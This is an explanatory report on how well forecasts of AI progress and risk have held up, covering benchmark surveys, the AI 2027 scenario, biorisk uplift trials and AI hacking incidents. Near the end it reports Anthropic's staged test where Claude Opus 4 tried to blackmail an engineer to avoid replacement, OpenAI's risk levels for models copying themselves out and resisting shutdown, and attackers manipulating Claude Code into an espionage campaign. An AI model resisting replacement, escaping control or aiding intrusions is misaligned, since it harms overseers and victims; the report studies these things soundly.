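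Even if the surprising benchmark results had convinced every superforecaster that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2070, their own answers imply that this would have closed only part of their gap with the experts over extinction risk. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, assuming that AGI would exist by 2070. AGI here meant roughly AI that can cheaply replace all human labour. On that assumption, the superforecasters who took part raised their estimate from 0.225% to 1%, which is still half the 2% that the experts had given without assuming AGI. The experts raised theirs to 6%.

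AI researchers haven't always underestimated progress. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) checked machine learning researchers' predictions about 32 narrow tasks, such as transcribing speech. They had expected about nine to be feasible by then, and he judged that ten were. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.19, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. It would have worsened to about 0.26 or 0.27 if they had expected every task to take 50% longer, or correspondingly less time. Text generation and coding had advanced faster than they expected, and robotics and game playing more slowly.

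The researchers' longer-range answers were less stable. When asked for the year by which machines would have an even chance of outperforming humans at every task, they gave a median answer of 40 years away. When asked for the probability that this would happen within 40 years, they gave 30%. They could still be right about next year's benchmarks, but this inconsistency is a reason not to rely on any single date for human-level AI.

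### Why predicting no change scores well

Individual superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament did no better than a rule that predicted no change on every question. Many questions were about unlikely events, such as the use of a bioweapon, that didn't occur. Others were about quantities that change slowly. A forecaster who gave a 5% chance to an attack that didn't happen scored slightly worse than the rule, which gave it no chance.

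Suppose forecasters consider 100 possible disasters in a year and two happen. A rule that gives each a 0% chance earns a Brier score of 0.020. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance to each of ten disasters, including the two that happen, and 0% to the rest scores 0.017. The forecaster is far more useful to people who have to prepare, because they can concentrate on ten dangers instead of 100, but the scores are nearly the same. In a year when none happens, the rule scores a perfect 0 and the forecaster 0.009.

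The rule can't serve as a warning system because it makes the same prediction the day before a disaster as on any other day. It also fails when the world changes quickly. In 2022, it would have predicted that AI benchmark scores would stay where they were.

A second rule, which continued existing trends, also beat individual forecasters in the tournament. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was no sign that it beat the trend rule. Following a trend makes sense for benchmark scores, which have years of data. It can't be used in the same way for deaths caused by AI takeover, because there have been no such deaths.

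### What worried forecasters expected of 2025

Unlike the tournament, which compared two groups, the AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025 covers a single group, most of whom were worried. AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, recruited 421 people through X and its newsletter. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, helped analyse the answers. Half of the respondents expected machines to be better and cheaper than human workers at every task by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that these machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

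If these people exaggerated AI in general, their forecasts for the next year should have been too high. On the benchmarks, they were not.

| Test | Score when the survey began | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
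| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The starting scores make the forecasts look bolder than some of them were. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a much stronger model. It raised the best scores to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath, and some people answered after seeing those results.

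The forecasters' largest benchmark error was underestimating progress in hacking by 20 points. Some had thought that companies would avoid reporting high scores on Cybench because these would attract scrutiny. The one clear overestimate was on SWE-bench Verified, which may be partly due to flaws in the benchmark. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems that models often failed. At least 59% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. These make up about a sixth of the benchmark, so a score of 88% would have been very hard to reach legitimately.

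On questions other than benchmarks, some forecasts were too low and others too high. The median forecaster expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. The median forecaster also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did, perhaps because people who think about AI all day overestimate how much others think about it.

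Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the seven questions about benchmarks, revenue and public concern, these ranges contained the answer about 77% of the time on average, which is good calibration. Calibration was worst for revenue, where the ranges contained the answer 58% of the time.

These results count against the idea that worried people exaggerate everything about AI. They don't show that worried people forecast better than sceptics, because the survey included so few sceptics. Epoch AI's analysis divided respondents by when they expected human-level AI, not by how likely they thought disaster was. Those who expected human-level AI after 2030 forecast the benchmark results slightly better than those who expected it sooner, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

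Staff of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, also took part in the survey. The group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* ranks three of them 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. These are impressive results for people with an unusually alarming view of the future, but they include only staff who agreed to be named. Eli Lifland, who helped decide how to score the survey, kept his rank private.

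The AI Futures Project notes that the forecasters were about right on benchmarks, but that it would be naive to conclude from this that their median date of 2030 for human-level AI is on track too. Epoch AI explains why. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects human-level AI to take decades, while Lifland expects it much sooner. They disagree less about how fast benchmark scores will rise than about how much those scores mean. If both predict the same scores, checking the scores can't show which of them is right about human-level AI.

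### Forecasting OpenAI's risk ratings

Respondents to the AI Digest survey also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its own models under its Preparedness Framework. The median forecast was 60% that the cybersecurity level would rise from low to medium, 65% that the level for autonomy (which covers abilities such as resisting shutdown) would do the same, and 30% that the level for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. All three rose. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI removed the category.

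All three ratings rose, but the forecasts earned a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, because respondents had thought the rise for weapons unlikely. Respondents expected too little alarm overall, since their probabilities implied only about a 12% chance that all three ratings would rise, if the ratings were independent.

These outcomes were OpenAI's own classifications, so they measure what the company decided about its models, not harm. Epoch AI takes the rise in the weapons classification as evidence that forecasters had underestimated how much models could help people without expert training. That goes further than OpenAI's precautionary wording. The survey did not include a question about whether anyone would use a model to make a weapon.

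### *AI 2027* against events

*AI 2027* (April 2025) presents its forecasts as a story with dates, so readers can check how closely events are following it. The AI Futures Project was the first to do so, grading its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each numerical prediction, it estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario. Overall, it put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and it judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on schedule.

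The 65% depends on how the authors combined their results. They averaged the predictions within each category, such as computing power or revenue, and then combined the categories. Weighting all 15 predictions equally would have produced a mean of 75% or a median of 84%. The authors rejected that method because seven of the 15 were about computing power, which they considered less important than what AI could do with it. Their reason is sensible, and the choice lowered their grade, but another author could have chosen differently after seeing the results.

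The choice of baseline can change whether AI progress appears slower or faster than predicted. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. It was growing at 66% of the pace shown in the graph published with the scenario, but that graph contained an error, and the growth was 104% of the pace the model should have shown.

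*AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. AI's help with research was graded as behind schedule, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. In replies collected by Second Thoughts, one of the graders agrees that the low mark is due more to this revision than to slow growth since then.

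Some of the predictions without numbers were easy. The scenario says that a leading company would train its model to follow a document of goals and rules, which was already true when the authors published it. It also says that by late 2025 a model could give terrorists substantial help with biological weapons. The authors graded this as apparently on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised their precautions for such risks. They thus credited a forecast about capability on the basis of official ratings, and neither the capability nor the ratings would show that terrorists have had any help.

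*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) graded the scenario again in August 2026 and put progress at 70–90% of the predicted pace, or about 75% as a single figure. Part of the difference from the earlier 65% may come from a change in the questions, because the update dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss, and some older ones about computing power. The largest error was in predicting public attention to AI. The scenario also wrongly predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026. If progress continues at 75% of the predicted pace, AI that can replace a leading company's human programmers would arrive in mid-2027.

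An independent tracker of 53 predictions from *AI 2027* lists 14 as confirmed, three as ahead of schedule and ten as on track, a total of 27, or 51%. Four are behind, 13 are "emerging" and nine can't be tested yet. Leaving out those last 22 raises the success rate to 87% (27 of 31). The tracker still has some of the weaknesses of the authors' self-grading, because the person who runs it chose what to count as a prediction and decides when its status changes, and because "on track" is a judgement about something that hasn't happened.

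An Anthropic model found thousands of unknown software flaws about a year before *AI 2027* predicted. The tracker's author treats this as the main example of risks arriving earlier than the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. But finding flaws is itself a capability, and the harm would come from somebody exploiting them. The example shows that AI improved faster at hacking than on other tests, as it did in the AI Digest survey.

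In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote an earlier detailed forecast called *What 2026 Looks Like*, in the form of a history of the coming years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" as an account of what then happened. That is impressive, because only researchers and hobbyists had used language models when he wrote it. However, the praise comes from another co-author of *AI 2027*, and people tend to remember the forecasts that came out well and forget the rest.

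Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027, has had a similarly mixed result. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of its main claims and finds three on track, two open, two too early to judge and one clearly wrong, the claim that open-source models would fade. The scorecard specifies in advance what evidence would change each grade, which makes it harder to adjust the standards later.

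Events have not yet tested the last step of *AI 2027*, in which AI agents turn against the people who built them. If AI is progressing at three-quarters of the pace the scenario forecast, sceptics have less reason to dismiss its technological predictions as fantasy, but they can still dispute that last step.

### The expert panel and forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now questions a larger group repeatedly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the panel's forecasts "fall far short" of what the heads of AI companies say about imminent superintelligence. Still, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set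 of famous questions in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a claim about one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. If mathematicians accept that AI solved it or substantially helped, the event the experts thought likely will have happened much sooner than they expected.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports the panel's forecasts for AGI, defined as AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they did, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Superforecasters on this panel therefore no longer expect AI to develop more slowly than the experts do. That doesn't mean they now fear it as much, since the 2022 superforecasters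 kept their extinction estimates low even when they assumed AGI.

The panel's caution may again be a mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. It also reports wide disagreement. The median forecast for one set of difficult programming problems was low, but a quarter of superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of them by 2030. The institute plans to identify the people who prove most accurate on such questions and examine their other beliefs. If those people are more worried than the rest, that would be better evidence for the signal claim than anything in the tournament.

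In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, readers pointed out that one question had asked panelists to predict a later judgement by others rather than state how likely they thought something was. The institute revised its report. The AGI question also depends on what panelists will later agree on, so its 80% figure includes a guess about opinion as well as technology.

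Some forecasters have, by their own account, underestimated how fast AI would progress. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey, is worried, writing that "we are profoundly unprepared" for the possibility of an intelligence explosion. In January 2026 she named five tasks she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones she put at about 20%. In August, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), published in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, reported that AI was reaching milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted.

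Her ten results are less decisive than that. Of the five easier tasks, AI had clearly managed two, playing a Pokémon game as well as a child and solving the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably managed a third, making a simple story game. It had not clearly done any of the five harder tasks, though she considered one met in spirit because AI had proved enough new mathematics. Planning a wedding remained far off. With more than four months left, these results are what one would expect if her original percentages were about right. Her sense that progress is faster is based on how early the successes came. She scored the results with help from two AI models.

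AI Digest is also running a survey for 2026, which stopped taking forecasts on 25 January and can't be fully scored until the year is over. Forecasts about more distant events have moved sharply even though there are no outcomes yet to check them against. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two large surveys of AI researchers held a year apart. The study, which language models drafted and researchers at the think tank RAND checked, concludes that the field has too few resolved forecasts to measure calibration. It advises governments to use AGI forecasts mainly to decide which scenarios to prepare for.

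### Safety teams are mostly missing

Very little of this evidence comes from the safety teams whose warnings are in dispute. The tournament's median forecasts on AI come from about 30 experts. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) divides its 277 experts into computer scientists, people in industry, economists and staff of policy think tanks, with no separate group for safety teams. AI Digest's respondents were mostly early in their careers, and about a quarter had no professional or academic experience in AI. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, but on its policy team.

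Early access to models should help safety teams most with near-term forecasts of capability. Forecasts of official ratings are a poor test of these teams, because the teams help set the ratings. A fair record would consist of forecasts about harms, with deadlines, that staff gave to someone outside the company before the outcome was known.

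## Biological weapons, where forecasts erred in both directions

In the standard threat model for AI and biological weapons, an untrained person gets expert help from an AI model, succeeds at laboratory work they would otherwise have failed at, and so makes a deadly outbreak more likely. Researchers have measured how much models know about virology and how much they help beginners in a laboratory, but they have only forecasts for the last step, the outbreak. Models acquired the knowledge years earlier than forecasters expected, but helped beginners in the laboratory much less than expected.

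### The virology test

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, developed the Virology Capabilities Test. The test has 322 questions about why experiments have failed and how to fix them, something that is hard to learn from textbooks. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took.

The Forecasting Research Institute used the test in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory research. Participants estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. They then estimated it again assuming that AI had reached particular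 abilities, including matching the best of five teams of virologists on the test.

Most participants did not expect AI to match the best team until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had matched it by April 2025, within months of the survey. Luca Righetti, who later helped run the laboratory trial, writes for METR that o3 also beat 94% of individual virologists on questions in their own specialties.

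This error mattered because the experts thought such a result would be dangerous. Their median estimate of the risk in 2028 was 0.3%, but it rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best team by early 2026. Anyone who gave both figures must have thought the chance of a match was at most 20%, since 20% of 1.5% already accounts for the full 0.3%. When o3 matched the virologists, they should have raised their estimate about fivefold, unless they decided that the test was a poorer guide to danger than they had assumed.

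### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI's usefulness in biology, ran a randomised trial between June and August 2025 to test the next step in the threat model. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions to work through tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Random assignment limited 76 of them to the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the usual safety filters switched off. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

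The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Five of the 76 people with only the internet did so (6.6%), compared with four of the 77 with models (5.2%).

Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict these figures before anyone knew them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The last column of the table shows the uplift, which is the success rate with models divided by the rate without them.

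| Median forecast, or result | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| What happened | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters came closest to the true success rates, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. But the groups were small, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant. The clearest difference, between the virologists and everyone else on the success rate with models, had a p-value of 0.065. The three groups kept the same order in more than three-quarters of resamples of the forecasts. This is modest evidence that forecasting skill helped more than knowledge of the subject.

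The forecasters were wrong about how many people with models would succeed. If the true rate had been 27%, the chance of seeing four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. It is less clear that they were wrong about uplift. They expected models to multiply the success rate by about 2.25, which is within the trial's 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. With two more successes, the group with models would have had a higher success rate than the group without them.

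When Active Site chose the size of the trial, it had expected much higher success rates, about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore only weak evidence that the models had no effect.

Hong and colleagues found signs of a smaller benefit when they looked at partial progress. People with models were ahead on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the task of growing human cells, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes the possibility of no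 benefit. If the estimate of 1.4 is right, the virologists came closest to predicting how much the models would help, although their forecasts of how many beginners would succeed were the furthest off.

### Why the test scores did not carry over

Both errors make sense if the test measures what a model knows and the trial measures what a beginner can do with it. Experts write the test questions in precise language. A beginner has to work out what to ask, notice wrong answers and carry out the steps by hand. By the end of the trial, people with models thought them less useful than they had in the second week, while people without models had come to think models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Someone learning to handle cells may get more from watching a person do it than from reading instructions.

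Beginners gain much more from models when the whole task takes place on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also outscored experts, who had no AI help, on three of the four tests that the experts had taken. The models included o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from the generation used in the laboratory trial, so better models can't explain why the two studies' results differed so much.

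The scores behind the fourfold figure were low. *Novice Uplift?*, a sceptical review of the study, puts accuracy at about 5% without models and 17% with them, so novices with models still got most answers wrong. The study was also small, with 47 people on the programming tasks and only ten on the rest. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so outscoring them does not show that a novice has expert ability.

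Even so, the result differs from those of older studies of written or computer-based work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 gave at most a slight, non-significant advantage over the internet, and a RAND exercise that found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without AI. These studies used different tasks from Zhang and colleagues', so the results don't establish a trend, but newer models are a plausible reason for the difference.

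Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. On the virology test, for example, novices with models scored 28%, while the latest models alone scored 55% to 61%, according to the Hindustan Times. Part of that difference arose because the novices used older models. Still, novices seem to miss much of a model's knowledge when they consult it, before any laboratory work begins.

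The conversations recorded during the Active Site trial suggest that hands-on skill was only part of the problem. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports what SecureBio and RAND found when they reread those conversations. They focused on one core task, in which participants first had to choose materials and a method. They could make that choice entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having chosen correctly, and only 12 of them finished the task, which made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. According to their notebooks, only 29 people made a final attempt that could have worked.

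The success rate in the hands-on part therefore rises from 12 in 56, or 21%, to 12 in 29, or 41%. The second figure is probably too high to apply to everyone else, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. But it suggests that bad advice held people back. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

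Developers can improve the advice their models give. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. If they are right, the low success rate in the 2025 trial is weaker evidence about 2026 models than it would be if poor lab technique had caused all the failures. SecureBio made the virology test and has an interest in showing that test scores matter, but its count is based on notebooks that other researchers could check.

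### How much of a barrier inexperience is

People who think safety teams exaggerate the biological threat often point to tacit knowledge, practical skill gained by doing a task that can't be fully written down. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera argues that instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been public for decades and that finding them was never the hard part. Biologists learn in the lab from someone more experienced and fail many times, and AI can't yet replace that apprenticeship. If Olvera is right, a model that gets the top score on every written test may add little to the danger.

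Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, written for SecureBio, that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on inexperience to prevent misuse. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory work, they argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills.

The trial's results partly support both sides. More than half of the beginners with only the internet grew cells successfully, a task that many people had thought depended on tacit knowledge. Yet only about 6% of all participants completed the three core tasks, even though Active Site supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and had simplified some of the work. An attacker would have to arrange the laboratory and materials without attracting attention. But an attacker might also have more than eight weeks, could ask other people for help, and would presumably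 be more determined than a student paid by the hour.

Machines could also do some of the work that now requires manual skill. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of multi-step, computer-based biology tasks, finds that leading AI agents match or exceed experts. In one laboratory test, a model wrote and ran the instructions for a liquid-handling robot. A beginner's lack of manual skill matters less if a robot does the handling, though an attacker would need access to one.

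### Whether to test novices or experts

The trial tested novices because there are so many of them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one person in a million would want to cause mass death, in a country with 100 million untrained adults and 100,000 trained biologists. On average, there would be 100 dangerous novices and 0.1 dangerous biologists. If AI gave each novice a one in 10,000 chance of success and each biologist a one in ten chance, the two groups would contribute the same risk. If the novice's chance were much lower than that, most of the risk would come from experts.

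Past cases give some support for worrying about experts. Trained scientists worked on the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme in the 1990s, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory had sent the 2001 anthrax letters.

Testing experts could also give earlier warning. Trained people know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer, so they are likely to benefit from a better model before novices do. If researchers wait for novices to succeed, the danger from experts could already have grown. But experts have less to gain from advice on basic techniques, and biologists differ so much in experience that it would be harder to form two comparable groups. One solution would be to compare each expert's results on similar tasks with and without a model.

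Righetti says in his METR post that the trial directly addressed only one threat model. He wants researchers to start piloting studies of whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons. He expects these studies to be much harder to run, because they would need closer oversight and because it is difficult to define success at something nobody has done before. Until someone runs them, the strongest laboratory evidence covers the group most people find easiest to imagine, which may not be the most dangerous.

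### From laboratory to outbreak

Even a large uplift in the laboratory would not show that an attack is likely. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, published in February 2026, reported that nobody had yet carried out a biological attack with AI's help. David Manheim, a researcher it quotes, thinks people should start by asking why there is so little terrorism. Most people don't want to commit it, and those who do rarely have the expertise and resources for a biological attack. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that AI will supply the missing expertise, which could make attacks more likely even if Manheim is right about why they have been rare.

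Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters for the probability that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after learning the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters had also seen one another's answers by then, so the trial may not account for the whole change.

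A small revision was reasonable. The forecast concerns 2028, when models will be better than those of mid-2025. It also covers laboratory accidents and attacks by experts, and a trial of novices provides very little evidence about either. Someone who attributed a third of the risk to novices using AI would only lower their forecast from 0.3% to 0.2% if they ruled out that risk completely.

The disagreement among the forecasters was far larger than the revision. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at least 200 times higher, at 1% or more. How well forecasters predicted the trial had little to do with how high they put the risk. The median estimate of the 15 most accurate forecasters fell from 0.18% to 0.10%, but their estimates also ranged widely. The range across all the forecasters narrowed notably after the results, though people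 who see each other's answers can converge without becoming more accurate.

The first survey took place after o3 had matched the best virologists, but the median was still 0.3%, the same as experts had given in the earlier study, before the match. If people had reacted as the 1.5% implied, the new median would have been several times higher. The two studies surveyed different groups, and some forecasters may not have known about o3. But people may also react more strongly to a result they are asked to imagine than to the same result once it has happened. That would fit the experiments in which imagining an outcome made it seem more likely. Asking the same experts before and after such a result would test this directly.

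Another of the 2025 experts' answers also suggests that they overrated the test. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.5% if AI scored high on the written test, and 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The difference could be noise, but the influenza estimate should have been much higher, because that ability is far more alarming than a high test score. Hindustan Times reports that results like those on the virology test also influenced AI developers' decisions to strengthen their safeguards.

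The trial was under way when OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology. The trial's result weakens the case that models of that generation gave beginners substantial help. But with only nine successes in total, the trial couldn't rule such help out, so its result doesn't make OpenAI's precaution a mistake.

### What safeguards might do

Experts in the 2025 study also estimated how much safeguards would reduce the risk. In the scenario where half of non-experts could make influenza virus, their median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% with safeguards in place. Companies would have to keep their most capable models' weights private and make it hard to bypass a model's safety rules with prompts, and major economies would have to require sellers of synthetic DNA and similar material to screen customers and orders. AI had added 0.95 percentage points to the estimated risk in this scenario,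 and these measures removed nearly 90% of that increase.

The experts were estimating how well the measures would work, since nobody had measured it. Later events have cast doubt on some of the conditions. In Zhang and colleagues' study, about 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information from models despite the safeguards. Companies have strengthened their safeguards since those models came out, but they can't do so for a model that anyone can download and alter. Strong models of that kind now exist, including the Chinese model Kimi K3.

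Screening DNA orders doesn't depend on which model an attacker uses. By November 2026 the United States had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a report in Science listed by the Homeland Security News Wire. Those rules would meet only part of the experts' condition, which covered major economies.

If the experts are right about safeguards, a safety team can warn of a fivefold rise in risk and still expect the risk to return close to its original level. Someone who quotes only the 1.5% leaves out the effect of the precautions that the forecast was partly meant to encourage.

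### Waiting for a trial of newer models

By November 2026, no one had published a laboratory trial of novices using that year's models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, comes closest. Reflection had a small number of novices plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, some with its new model Beam and some with Kimi K3. Plans made with Beam scored lower. This suggests that Beam adds little to what attackers could already get, but it does not show how much either model helps compared with the internet alone. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, and Reflection says its own laboratory trials are at an early stage.

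Companies often have between a few days and a few weeks to decide on a model's release after finishing it. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year to set up and run, and four new leading models came out during that time. Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year, separately from product launches, to check whether the quicker tests are still informative. The first trial cost $1.9 million, but he thinks finding people who can run the next one is a bigger obstacle than the money.

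After learning the 2025 results, forecasters expected 7% of novices with models to complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. In a group of 77, 7% would mean five or six successes instead of four, too small a change to distinguish from luck. Detecting a modest improvement would require many more people or easier tasks, but a group of 77 would be enough to detect a large one. For example, if 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, about 19 of the 77 people with models would finish. The forecasters said in advance that, given such a result, they would put the annual risk of a major human-caused outbreak at 0.7%.

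## Hacking and unauthorised action by AI agents, in scenario and in fact

AI agents have already hacked real companies, so forecasts of AI hacking can be compared with real events, which is not yet possible for forecasts of AI-assisted outbreaks. In 2025 and 2026, agents broke into computer systems, copied private data and tried to deceive real people. If safety teams had described these events in advance, their other warnings may deserve more weight, depending on how closely the descriptions match what happened and how many of the events they described have not happened.

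### What safety teams had described

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) is the first version of the policy that the company later used to rate ChatGPT agent and the Codex models. It defines four risk levels, from Low to Critical, in several fields. In cybersecurity, a Medium model would make skilled operators more than twice as fast at important parts of an attack. A High model could find and exploit valuable flaws in well-defended systems without human help. A Critical model could do the same for all software, or could devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended systems given only a general goal.

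The framework has similar levels for autonomy. A Medium model could acquire resources, for example by renting a server. A Critical model could copy itself out of the company's control, survive and multiply on the internet, or do AI research without human help. OpenAI thought a model able to escape or multiply might also adapt to attempts to shut it down.

OpenAI gave no dates or probabilities for any of this. It called its thresholds "speculative" and its list of dangers "almost certainly not exhaustive". It defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severely harm or kill many people. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the document but found it "very vague" in several places and thought the Critical thresholds too high. Both complaints affect the comparison with real events, because vague descriptions are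 easy to match with later incidents, and a serious incident can fall short of a high threshold.

One sentence in the framework addressed a risk close to what happened in 2026. To protect against Critical risks, OpenAI wanted dependable evidence that a model would not start Critical-level tasks "unless explicitly instructed to do so".

Anthropic's best-known scenario was an experiment. In *Agentic Misalignment*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's May 2025 description of it. Staff gave Claude Opus 4 invented emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The model would "often attempt to blackmail the engineer" by threatening to reveal the affair. Anthropic later tested 16 models and reported that the problem was not unique to its own. The tests were staged, so they don't measure how often models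 would attempt blackmail in ordinary use.

In December 2025, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI's models had improved from 27% to 76% on a hacking exercise between August and November. The company expected the trend to continue and was planning as though each new model could reach "High" cybersecurity risk.

### An espionage campaign run by people

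By then, Anthropic had reported a real attack. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes activity that the company detected in mid-September 2025, made public in November and blamed on a group sponsored by the Chinese state. According to SecureWorld, a cybersecurity news site, the attackers manipulated Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, into doing 80–90% of the work and targeted about 30 organisations. Anthropic said they succeeded in a small number of cases.

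The campaign fits OpenAI's description of Medium risk. If the 80–90% refers to working time, people did only 10–20% of the work, so they could have worked five to ten times as fast as without the model. The campaign fits the description of High risk less well, because people were still involved. The attackers got what they asked for, so it is also not a case of AI acting against its users' wishes.

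Before the campaign, Anthropic had measured its models' hacking abilities doubling in six months and had expected attackers to use them more, but how quickly they did so still stood out to the company. Its safety staff had correctly predicted the increase and had apparently not overestimated its speed.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

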